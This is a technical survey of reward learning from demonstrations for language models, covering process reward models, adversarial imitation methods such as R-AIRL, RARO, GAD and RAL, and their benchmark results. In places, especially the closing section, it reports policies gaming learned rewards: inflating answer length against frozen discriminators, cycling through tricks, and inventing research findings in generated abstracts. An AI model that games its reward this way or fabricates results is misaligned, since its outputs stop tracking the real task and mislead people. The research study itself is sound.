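Demonstrations can supply a reward for individual steps, but the three main methods for learning one also use correct final answers, and much of their success seems to depend on those answers. Step rewards matter most for long solutions and programs, where a single score for the whole response gives little information about what to change.

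### One verdict for many steps

RLVR usually checks only the final answer. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and only one is right. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the right solution scores 0.875 and each wrong one scores −0.125, before any rescaling. Every token in a solution gets that solution's score. If a wrong solution has six sound steps and an error in the seventh, training makes all seven less likely. If all eight solutions fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is the *credit-assignment problem*.

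A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of a solution, while an *outcome reward model* predicts whether the whole solution is correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained both kinds and used each to pick the best of 100 solutions per problem from recent science and mathematics exams. Selecting with the PRM gave a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for a majority vote among the 100 answers. The two models were trained on different data, but the PRM also did better in a smaller, controlled comparison.

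Its training set contained about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions. Labellers had to pass a 30-question test before they started, and the researchers kept checking their work. In the main phase, only 13% of the solutions reached the right answer, but labellers judged 74% of the steps they reviewed to be correct. Marking a whole solution wrong would not have shown which of its steps were correct.

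One cheaper way to label steps, which *LeanPRM* (2026) describes in its summary of the field, is to have a model finish the solution several times from each step and count how often it gets the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after the third step but only one of eight after the fourth, the fourth step is probably a mistake. With eight continuations per step, a 20-step solution needs 160. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reduces the time and computation by more than 80% by measuring how much each step raises a model's probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. Both approaches require a known correct answer. For agents that act in an environment, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct until the eventual outcome.

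### Expert reasoning against the model's own

Worked solutions are easier to collect than labels for their steps. *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a discriminator on expert and model-written reasoning and uses its log-odds as the reward, as AIRL does in control tasks. In the first version of the method, the positive examples were expert solutions, and the negative examples were the model's solutions plus copies of both with deliberate errors: a flipped sign, an altered number, or a final answer replaced by an earlier intermediate result.

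The revised version, R-AIRL, sorts solutions by whether their final answer agrees with the expert's, and again adds corrupted expert solutions as negative examples. Its reward can be *sparse* (one score at the end), *interval* (scores at intervals along the solution) or *dense* (a score for every token). The table shows the average accuracy of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and medical questions (MedReason).

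| Training method | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.1% | 49.7% | 70.8% |
| R-AIRL, sparse | 85.6% | 49.1% | 71.2% |
| R-AIRL, interval | 78.1% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| R-AIRL, dense | 64.2% | 45.6% | 71.2% |
| Outcome reward | 88.0% | 53.0% | 74.6% |

R-AIRL's one large gain over SFT came on GSM8K, from the sparse version, which scores only the end of the solution. Results with the dense reward varied widely there, from 38.4% for Qwen2.5-7B to 89.6% for Qwen3-4B. Making the learned reward more detailed therefore did not improve it as a training signal. The sparse version works much like a learned outcome reward, because its discriminator is trained on labels that depend on the final answer.

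The first version, which did not sort solutions by their answers, beat SFT on only one of four models. On GSM8K, it scored 71% to SFT's 67% with Qwen2.5-7B, but 32% to SFT's 55% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Other settings also changed between the versions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of sorting. But Fanconi and colleagues conclude from their own tests that agreement with the expert's answer is key to a reward that tracks reasoning rather than style.

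The second use of the reward is to choose among several solutions from the SFT model. With 16 solutions per GSM8K problem, picking the one with the highest reward was 3.7 to 11.3 percentage points more accurate than picking at random. A majority vote, which needs no reward model, gained 4.6 to 15.6 points. Across GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, picking by reward was more accurate than the vote in only 5 of 18 comparisons, and weighting the votes by reward changed the vote's accuracy by between −0.3 and +2.2 points. The reward is more useful when there are too few solutions for a vote. With two, it added 2.3 to 6.4 points on GSM8K.

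### Taking turns between reward and policy

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) returns to maximum-entropy IRL and, like the earlier methods, alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy.

In theory, each reward update should compare the expert's solutions with those of the best policy for the current reward, but finding that policy for each update would take far too long. rePIRL samples from the current policy instead and corrects for the difference by giving each solution a weight of exp(r)/π, where r is its reward and π is its probability under the policy. Suppose two solutions have the same reward, but the policy generates one 80% of the time and the other 20%. The rarer one gets four times the weight each time it appears, which cancels the imbalance.

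The method needs the expert's finished solutions, but not its token probabilities, its reward function or any further access to it. In the experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote four solutions to each of 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 coding problems. Solutions from DeepSeek-R1 gave comparable results in mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks. The outcome-reward runs used RLOO, a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO.

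| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, maths | Qwen2.5-3B, coding | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| SFT | 20.6% | 21.4% | 25.7% | 31.5% |
| Outcome reward | 31.7% | 24.1% | 38.4% | 35.5% |
| SFT, then outcome reward | 25.7% | 21.6% | 34.7% | 35.3% |
| rePIRL | 33.5% | 27.7% | 41.6% | 39.8% |

SFT on Claude's solutions made both models worse, so the outcome reward is a better comparison for rePIRL. rePIRL's lead over the outcome reward is clearest in coding. In mathematics, it leads by 1.8 points with the smaller model, but most of that lead comes from the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, of which rePIRL solved three and the outcome-reward model solved one. Those scores are based on one answer per problem. When Wu and colleagues averaged over 16 random answers, the lead in mathematics was 0.7 points for the smaller model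 and 1.2 for the larger.

These results do not come from demonstrations alone. In the main experiments, the policy's reward combines the learned reward with an outcome reward that has 10 or 20 times the weight. The reward model also treats the policy's own correct solutions as expert ones. Without that step, the smaller model's average in mathematics fell to 31.7%, the same as with the outcome reward alone. When Wu and colleagues instead removed the outcome reward from the policy's objective, the smaller model still gained 13.6 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It reached 59.6%, compared with 63.6% for the outcome reward. The learned reward therefore carries information about correctness, but some of it may come from sorting solutions by their answers.

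### The model as its own expert

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, take most of their expert demonstrations from the model itself. The model attempts 160,000 mathematics and coding problems, and its correct solutions serve as demonstrations. An AIRL discriminator compares these solutions with the policy's current attempts, treating each reasoning step as one action. The policy then trains on an equal mixture of the resulting step reward and an outcome reward.

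Using the model's own solutions gives the ideal step reward a simple meaning. By Bayes' rule, the ratio between a step's probability in correct solutions and its probability in all the policy's solutions is

(chance of success after the step) / (chance of success before it).

The ideal reward is the logarithm of this ratio. A step that lowers the chance of a right answer from 60% to 20% gets a reward of log(1/3) ≈ −1.1, and a step that leaves the chance unchanged gets zero, whatever its wording. Sampling continuations from every step estimates the same chances, so AIRL-S can be understood as a way to learn them without that sampling. The match is only approximate because the store also holds solutions from earlier versions of the policy. It can also contain right answers reached through bad reasoning.

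Jin and colleagues varied the mixture of rewards for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. AMC is a set of 83 competition problems, and MBPP tests basic Python programming.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AMC | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6% | 54.2% | 81.6% |
| Step only | 79.4% | 57.8% | 80.7% |
| Equal mixture | 80.2% | 59.0% | 83.3% |

The step reward did better than the outcome reward in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. The mixture of the two did best on all three tests, though the differences are small on AMC, where 3.6 points is three problems. Across eight benchmarks, the mixture raised the model's average score from 48.9% to 57.5%.

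The learned reward also helped choose among 64 solutions. It did 2.4 points better than a PRM trained on labels from sampled continuations, averaged over four models that generated the solutions. It raised a much weaker Mistral model's AMC score from 7.2% to 24.1%, although three other PRMs raised it to between 20.7% and 23.0%.

### How much outside supervision is left?

None of the three methods needs people to label steps. They get their expert solutions and their judgments of final answers from different sources.

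| Method | Expert solutions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL | Required | Taken from the expert's solutions |
| rePIRL | Required | Required for the main results |
| AIRL-S | Optional | Required |

R-AIRL comes closest to learning from demonstrations alone, but a demonstration that ends in a number or a multiple-choice letter also supplies a final answer to check against. If the expert's answer is wrong, R-AIRL penalises correct solutions. AIRL-S relies least on expert demonstrations and most on an answer checker. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks may need other ways of judging success.

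*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a process reward model (PRM) without step labels or correct answers. It relies on a language model's existing ability to evaluate reasoning, so the supervision comes from that model's earlier training.

### Correctness or the expert's style?

As with rewards for whole answers, a discriminator may learn to recognize the expert's style instead of checking the reasoning. R-AIRL makes it harder to rely on style by including corrupted expert solutions among the negative examples and model solutions that reach the expert's answer among the positive ones, so that both styles appear in each set.

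Tests of the first version, which used corruption but no sorting by answers, gave mixed results. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the reward's correlation was 0.27 with correctness and at most 0.15 with several measures of format. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the reward correlated almost as strongly with following a strict format (0.29) as with correctness (0.33). Corruption still helped, raising the larger model's accuracy from 31% to 49%. In the revised version, a randomly chosen correct solution scored above an incorrect one between 60% and 87% of the time, depending on the model, the task and the type of reward, compared with 50% by chance. The dense reward was weakest on MMLU-Pro, at 60% for two of the three models.

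Locating the first error, the third use of R-AIRL's reward, tests more directly whether the reward measures reasoning, because a reward can predict the final answer fairly well without identifying where a solution went wrong. In the examples Fanconi and colleagues print, the dense reward drops sharply at the first wrong step and mostly stays low afterwards. The revised version of their paper also compares the reward's success at finding errors with chance. But the errors in this test are swapped operators and changed numbers, much like those the discriminator was trained to penalise. A discriminator that detects "7 × 8 = 54" might still miss that a solution answers the wrong question or omits a case.

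Two features of the training also give reason to doubt that a low score marks the exact mistake. In the first version, the discriminator learns from a label for the whole solution, so it has to infer which tokens were wrong. Lightman and colleagues trained their outcome reward model the same way, repeating one label for every token, and it was the weaker of their two models. The training formula also adds discounted later rewards to each token's score, so earlier tokens share the penalty for an error. With a discount factor of 0.9 per token, a correct token ten places before an error still receives 35% of the penalty. A more convincing test would use mistakes that models make on their own, with human labels for the first wrong step.

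## How well does GAIL's adversarial loop work on language models?

Researchers tried adversarial training on text within a year of GAIL's publication, and for several years it did worse than ordinary likelihood training. Versions published since late 2025 beat SFT on most of the tasks tested, and they matched or nearly matched RLVR on a few puzzles with checkable answers. Part of the gain comes from letting the model reason before it answers, which SFT on bare answers does not teach. On everyday chat, a method that takes about a tenth of the time did roughly as well.

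### Early text GANs

When a GAN generates images, the discriminator's gradient passes directly into the generator. This doesn't work for text, because tokens are discrete and can't shift slightly towards better ones. *SeqGAN* (2017), whose generator was a small recurrent network, avoided this problem by using the discriminator's output as a reward, as GAIL does. It scored a partial sentence by having the generator complete it several times and averaging the discriminator's outputs.

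In *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018) identified two weaknesses in adversarial text generators: the reward was too sparse, and the generator produced only a few kinds of sentence. They used maximum-entropy IRL instead, with a reward for each word and an entropy bonus for the generator.

That collapse also made the GANs' early results look better than they were. Any language model can produce better but less varied text by sampling at a lower temperature, which favours its most likely tokens. If one token has a probability of 60% and the only alternative has 40%, halving the temperature raises the first to 69%. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) therefore compared models over a range of temperatures, measuring quality and diversity together. At the same level of diversity, models trained by plain likelihood produced better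 text than the GANs.

*TextGAIL* (2021) moved the loop to pretrained models, with GPT-2 as the generator and another pretrained network as the discriminator. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues point out in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) that TextGAIL also trained its generator directly on the human texts. TextGAIL's tests measured quality and diversity, not whether the learned reward could lead a model to exact answers.

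Current systems have several advantages over these earlier ones. The student starts as a capable model, so its first samples already vary in quality and the discriminator can reward the better ones. The discriminator is a large language model too, so it can in principle detect wrong answers as well as odd wording. The policy-gradient methods that recent systems mostly use, such as GRPO, are also more stable.

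### Imitating a teacher that sells only text

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token, and the companies behind proprietary models often provide only text. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, put a discriminator in the place of those probabilities. Their method, *generative adversarial distillation* (GAD), works as follows:

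1. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answers 200,000 prompts taken from real conversations with chatbots.
2. In a warm-up stage, the student trains on these answers with SFT. Meanwhile the discriminator, a copy of the student that outputs a single score, learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's.
3. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, the discriminator scores them, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards.
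4. The discriminator trains on the new answers, each paired with the teacher's answer to the same prompt. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

The discriminator's loss is the Bradley–Terry loss of an ordinary reward model, with the teacher's answer as the preferred one. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed student, the optimal score for an answer is the log of the ratio of its probability under the teacher to its probability under the student, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. AIRL uses the same reward, which corresponds to the reverse KL divergence. In a toy problem where the teacher's distribution had several peaks and the student's could have only one, GAD settled on a peak that the student could reach, while SFT spread the student over all of them.

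GPT-4o answered each test prompt, then graded its own answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The chat-quality score is the student's percentage of the combined grades, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before training | SFT | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
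| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The 14-billion-parameter student finished slightly above its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, but it had started only 1.7 points below, which is roughly half a grade on GPT-4o's ten-point scale. On one of the other three test sets, the student scored 50.0 before training and GPT-5-Chat scored 49.9. Because the two models can score about the same on this measure before training, it can't establish that training closed the gap between them.

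Length is another complication. The 14-billion-parameter student averaged 439 tokens after GAD, compared with 322 before it and 329 for the teacher. A close imitator would not have written answers a third longer than its teacher's, and GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail when grading. Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o's score to choose which checkpoint of each run to report. Their human evaluation is more reassuring. In almost every comparison with the original model or the SFT model, annotators preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the other answer less than 30% of the time.

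All the models in the GPT-4o evaluation sampled at one temperature, so the old objection about temperature could still apply. Ma and colleagues partly addressed it by retraining GAD on the same teacher answers, having every model always choose its most likely token, and using three other models as judges. GAD still beat SFT on average over four test sets. Its lead was 1.1 to 2.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter Llama student. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, it was 1.9 points under one judge, 0.5 under another and 0.1 under the third. The advantage over SFT on chat therefore seems real but small, and for some students it depends on the judge.

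### Learning to reason from bare answers

A teacher's chat answers contain nearly everything the student has to learn, but the solution to a puzzle may be a single line that leaves out all the work of finding it. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces *relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation* (RARO) for the second case. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and only the answer can be compared with an expert's.

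Their derivation starts from the goal of raising the probability of the expert's answer. That probability is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to the answer, and there are too many to add up. They therefore search for a reward whose best policy under a KL penalty makes the expert's answers likely, as *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* did for ordinary fine-tuning. Each update raises the reward of the expert's answers and lowers that of the policy's own, and the policy then trains on the new reward with GRPO. Neither step requires computing the sum.

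Cai and colleagues compute the reward with a *critic*, a language model that reasons about an answer and then labels it "expert" or "policy". The reward is the probability that the critic labels the answer "expert". Updating the reward then becomes reinforcement learning for the critic, which receives 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, so GRPO can train both the critic and the policy.

A critic that reads one answer at a time did poorly in practice. As the policy improves, this critic ends up guessing, which makes the reward noisy. RARO's critic instead reads the expert's answer and the policy's answer together, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In the mathematical tasks, a tie earns the critic 0.55. Guessing between two equally good answers earns 0.5 on average, so the critic does best by declaring a tie unless it is more than 55% sure.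 The policy earns 1 if the critic prefers its answer and 0.6 for a tie, which gives it a steady reward for matching the expert. The derivation from likelihood covers only the one-answer critic, so the version that works best has weaker theoretical support.

A single model plays both roles, which saves memory. Half of the critic's practice comes from the latest answers and half from a store of earlier ones. The experiments used Qwen2.5 models on three tasks:

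- Countdown, here in a version where the model must combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions.
- DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, from which the researchers removed the worked reasoning.
- Poetry, where the experts are about 40,000 published poems and GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each one.

The table shows accuracy or, for poetry, the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published one. The fourth row shows the best result among three other methods that learn from demonstrations without a checker.

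| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 35.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Best other method | 40.4 | 37.7 | 49.3 | 5.1 |
| RLVR | 57.7 | 50.9 | 66.2 | – |

RARO beat the best method without a checker by 13.7 points on Countdown, by 8.2 on DeepMath with the largest model and by 19.1 on poetry. The comparison with SFT needs care because the SFT model was trained on answers alone and so learned to answer without reasoning. Its accuracy on Countdown was 40.7% however many tokens it was allowed, while RARO's rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens, which was worse than SFT, to 61.3% with 4,096. In one printed solution, the RARO model tries 19 combinations that fail before it finds one that works. The expert answers show no such search, and the model learned to search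 because the critic rewarded the answers that searching led to.

RLVR is the fairer comparison for a reasoning model, and RARO trailed it by 3.3 points on Countdown and by 6.7 to 9.6 points on DeepMath, depending on model size. This fits the idea of a generation–verification gap. Anyone can check a Countdown solution with simple arithmetic, but a critic may have to solve a DeepMath problem to know whether an answer is right. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the pattern is only suggestive.

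The critic is also useful after training. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. The competing answers all came from the same model and differed little in style, so the critic must have learned something about correctness.

Each RARO training step took 15% longer than an RLVR step on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic has to be trained before its rewards can improve the policy. The largest runs used 32 H100 GPUs. On poetry, the rewards of both the policy and the critic rose and fell during training, although the poems improved overall.

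### A separate judge

Bou and colleagues stay closer to the original GAIL. In their *reinforced adversarial learning* (RAL), a separate language model, the judge, receives a prompt and one final answer, without the policy's reasoning, and outputs a single token classifying the answer as reference or generated. The policy's reward is the probability the judge assigns to "reference". Like the related method VARL, RAL uses the probability directly, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1, whereas the log-odds that AIRL uses can grow without limit and make training erratic.

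A separate judge can also be much larger than the policy. Bou and colleagues tested this on three tasks where a program can check the answer, but they used the program only to measure results. A policy with 0.6 billion parameters had to multiply two four-digit numbers. One with 1.7 billion had to do Countdown-Code, which asks for a Countdown solution inside a small Python program. One with 8 billion had to work out a molecule's chemical formula from its SMILES string, a text notation for its structure. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are accuracies, except on Countdown-Code, where a well-formed program that fails its test still earns 0.2.

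| Method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge (4B, 32B, 32B) | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |
| RLVR | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| RLVR reward multiplied by judge's | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |

With a large enough judge, RAL matched RLVR on the first two tasks and beat it on the third. A learned reward can beat a correct one because the checker's reward on formulas is all or nothing, so the model learns nothing from a GRPO group without a right answer. The judge still scores some wrong answers higher than others, and its scores tended to be higher for answers closer to the truth. This correlation was stronger for larger judges.

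Training time also mattered. On Countdown-Code, small judges stopped helping or made the policy worse, while the 32-billion-parameter judge overtook RLVR after about 4,000 steps. Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the runs with a checker, so its results come from both more training and a bigger second model.

The SFT scores have the same explanation as in RARO's experiments. The SFT models answered without reasoning, and a small network can rarely multiply four-digit numbers without intermediate steps. On chemical formulas, where direct answers work well, SFT beat every reinforcement-learning method by a wide margin. The loop may therefore be slower and less effective than SFT when a model can learn to produce the answer directly.

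The judges also had help beyond the examples. On Countdown-Code, the judge's instructions listed the rules a valid solution must satisfy, and on multiplication they described the references as exact products. Multiplications and formulas have only one right answer, so a simple program could have used the dataset as an answer key. The multiplication run went through its 20,000 questions about 19 times, which gave the judge plenty of opportunity to memorise answers. These tasks show that the loop can turn reference answers into an accurate reward, but they are weaker evidence about tasks where no answer key could exist.

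Two experiments on scientific writing test that case. In the first, an 8-billion-parameter model always received the same instruction, to write a plausible research abstract, and the reference abstracts were all biomedical. With a 14-billion-parameter judge that kept learning, nearly all of the model's abstracts became biomedical, and their variety fell at first but then returned to about its starting level. For comparison, Bou and colleagues had a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, choose between a real abstract and a generated one, after telling it that the real ones were biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts described the effect of microplastics on Pacific oysters, which isn't a biomedical subject.

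In the second, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. The judge had 235 billion parameters. Evaluators saw a real abstract and a generated one side by side and tried to identify the generated one. The table shows the percentage of pairs they got wrong, so 50% means they could not tell the difference.

| Writer | Five language-model judges | Biomedical researchers |
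|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 21 |
| Original 32B model | At most 4 | 44 |
| SFT | 4 | – |
| RAL | 35 | 55 |

The language-model judges provide the clearer evidence. They almost always recognised the SFT model's abstracts, so the loop captured something about real abstracts that SFT on the same 20,000 examples had missed. The researchers' results are harder to interpret. The original model already fooled them 44% of the time, more often than three much stronger models did, so fooling them is evidently not a measure of writing well. The 95% interval for RAL, 46% to 64%, includes 50%, and its lower end is only 2 points above the original model's score. The researchers did not evaluate the SFT abstracts.

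Real grant abstracts usually describe preliminary results, so the judge rewards abstracts that do the same. In one printed example, the generated abstract claims that a new treatment for kidney injury has already outperformed a leading drug in mice. The model was given only a title, so this finding is made up. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the generator and the judge real results in future.

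### Keeping the two sides in balance

The loop can break down in several ways. If the discriminator learns too fast, it gives all the student's answers rewards near zero, which removes the reward differences GRPO depends on. If it forgets what it has learned, the student can return to tricks that used to work. If it stops learning, the student exploits it. In a version of GAD with a frozen discriminator, this happened after about 300 steps, and answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens.

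Several of the safeguards against these failures have been tested by removing them one at a time. The GAD rows show the GPT-4o score on chat, and the RARO rows show the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath.

| Device | Method | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up for the discriminator | GAD, 7B | 49.0 | 50.8 |
| Loss that compares pairs of answers | GAD, 3B | 47.9 | 48.9 |
| Critic that reads both answers | RARO | 36.9% | 41.3% |
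| Option to declare a tie | RARO | 38.6% | 41.3% |
| Critic that reasons first | RARO | 35.9% | 41.3% |
| Replay of old answers | RARO | 35.4% | 41.3% |

Replay made the largest difference. Without it, Cai and colleagues saw the policy cycle through a fixed set of tricks until the critic labeled every pair a tie. The final model was no better than SFT. A critic that didn't reason also ended up labeling every pair a tie. The RARO figures have a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the benefit of the tie option is less certain.

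GAD compares pairs of answers more loosely than RARO does, because its discriminator scores each answer separately and only the loss compares the scores. This takes less compute, and the discriminator can still ignore features that both answers to a prompt share.

RAL's judge evaluates one answer at a time, so Bou and colleagues control it in other ways. They pause its training when its recent accuracy rises above a threshold, 75% in most of the experiments, and resume after at most 50 skipped updates even if accuracy is still high. For the grant abstracts, they also used replay for a third of each training batch and gave rewards with a separate copy of the judge. At each step, this copy moves only a small fraction of the way towards the newly trained judge, so a sudden change in the judge reaches the policy gradually. They didn't test these methods separately. Even with all of them, the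 proportion of language-model judges that the policy fooled rose and fell repeatedly during training.

Ma and colleagues studied replay in GAD by filling half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from a pool of 4,096 recent ones. The student still trains only on its latest answers. In their example, the teacher gives answer A rather than B 80% of the time, and the student has just dropped to 20% from a recent average of 50%. A discriminator trained only on the latest answers scores A 2.8 higher than B. With the pool, the difference is 2.0, so the student gets a smaller push toward A.

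The pool steadies training, but it also makes the reward lag behind the student. Suppose the student in the example reaches the teacher's 80% while the pool still averages 50%. An up-to-date discriminator would score the two answers equally, but the pooled one still gives A a lead of 0.77 and pushes the student past the teacher. Keeping the pool small and recent limits the overshoot. The mathematical case for the method assumes that the reduction in noise outweighs this kind of bias, and only experiments can show whether it does.

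In the experiments it apparently did. With equal computation for the discriminator, the pool raised GAD's average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points for both students under all three judges. This gain is as large as GAD's own lead over SFT in most of these tests. In a run that tracked the discriminator's accuracy on fresh pairs, it fell below chance once with the pool and six times without it. The researchers repeated training only three times for each student, and all the tests use chat.

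Results differ on how large the discriminator should be. RAL improved with judges up to 19 times the size of the policy. In GAD, doubling the discriminator's size lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8 with the smallest student and from 50.8 to 50.5 with the next smallest. *GLARE* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) paired a 7-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter discriminator, partly to save money and partly to keep the discriminator from winning too early.

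Two differences might explain this. RAL pauses the discriminator when it gets too far ahead of the policy, so a larger one can use its knowledge without overwhelming the policy. RAL's puzzles also require the discriminator to work out whether an answer is correct, which takes more ability than recognising a teacher's style in chat. Testing a large discriminator on chat with and without the pause would help separate the two explanations, but nobody has done this yet.

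GLARE trains a model to continue transcripts of real meetings, using a discriminator that learns to rank the actual continuation above several generated ones. Human evaluators compared continuations from five sources in pairs. GLARE won 66% of its comparisons on usefulness and 70% on human-likeness, against 58% and 55% for SFT, while the actual continuations did best on both. Each pairing used only 50 test cases. Training took about 32 hours on eight A100 processors. Huang and colleagues also tried training against a fixed reward model and against a frozen discriminator, and both runs collapsed.

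### Is a snapshot of the student enough?

Distilling the 14-billion-parameter student with GAD took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that most of this computation is unnecessary when the teacher is clearly better than the student. Their method collects one answer to each prompt from the student before any training. After a short warm-up with SFT on the teacher's answers, it runs DPO with the teacher's answer as preferred and the student's original answer as rejected. It uses no discriminator, and the student generates no text during training. They call the approach *semi on-policy* because the rejected answers are the student's own but never change.

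SODA equalled or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, by 0.9 points on average. The lead was about 0.2 points for the smallest Qwen student and 1.6 for the larger Llama. Training a 7-billion-parameter student on eight H100s took about 4 hours instead of 40 and used 27% less memory. The speedup is far too large to be measurement error, but the quality lead is less certain because Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original paper instead of retraining its models. Small differences in the set-up or the judge could account for a gap of this size. The SODA results table also omits the 14-billion-parameter student, GAD's most impressive case.

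A student seems to learn more when the rejected answers are its own than when they come from another model. The smallest Qwen student scored 49.2 on the main chat test when the rejected answers were its own original ones, 48.0 when they came from a Llama model and 47.7 when they were deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini, compared with 47.5 for SFT.

More surprisingly, the same student's score fell to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on the timing, when Chen and colleagues replaced the rejected answers with new ones partway through training. They attribute this to the partly trained student's answers no longer being clearly worse than the teacher's. DPO treats the rejected answer as worse in every pair, so it keeps lowering the probability of answers that may be good. GAD's discriminator can give two similar answers similar scores, and RARO's critic can rate them as tied. Adversarial methods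 can therefore use fresh samples in a way that SODA cannot, though this has not produced better scores on chat. Chen and colleagues expect their own method to weaken as the student approaches the teacher's ability, and recommend it only for small models.

SODA may also be limited to tasks where the demonstration contains most of what the student needs. Cai and colleagues tested a similar method as a baseline, running up to three rounds of DPO from the SFT model with the expert's answer preferred to a sampled one. It scored 40.4% on Countdown, compared with 54.4% for RARO. On DeepMath with the largest model, it scored 36.9%, below both SFT and the untrained model. This isn't an exact test of SODA, because the rejected answers came from the SFT model instead of the original one. But both methods adjust the probability of the answers they are shown, and an answer without reasoning gives them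 no reasoning to reinforce. DPO came closer to RARO on poetry, where GPT-5 gave the 3-billion-parameter model a quality score of 69.8 out of 100, compared with 71.9 for RARO. In direct comparisons with the published poems, however, DPO won only 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for RARO.

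## Does an imitation reward prevent reward hacking or invite it?

An imitation reward can make *reward hacking* (scoring highly in ways the designer did not want) much harder. It has worked best alongside a separate correctness check, on tasks where the hack is easy to see and rare in the demonstrations. On its own, it sometimes teaches a model the demonstrators' style without their accuracy. Once the reward is no longer being trained, the model can exploit it like any other learned reward.

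### How a fixed reward fails

When Wiliński and colleagues froze PARED's discriminator, the policy's answers grew to almost three times the length of the demonstrations, an example of *over-optimisation*. A learned reward is accurate only near its training data. Optimisation moves the policy away from that data, towards responses that score highly partly because of errors in the reward.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimised policies against the smaller models, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, it followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting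 policy. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the score would peak at d = 2, which takes about 150 responses per prompt, and return to its starting level at d = 4. To explain the fall, Gao and colleagues suggest that if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Going from 10,000 to 100 million comparisons doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

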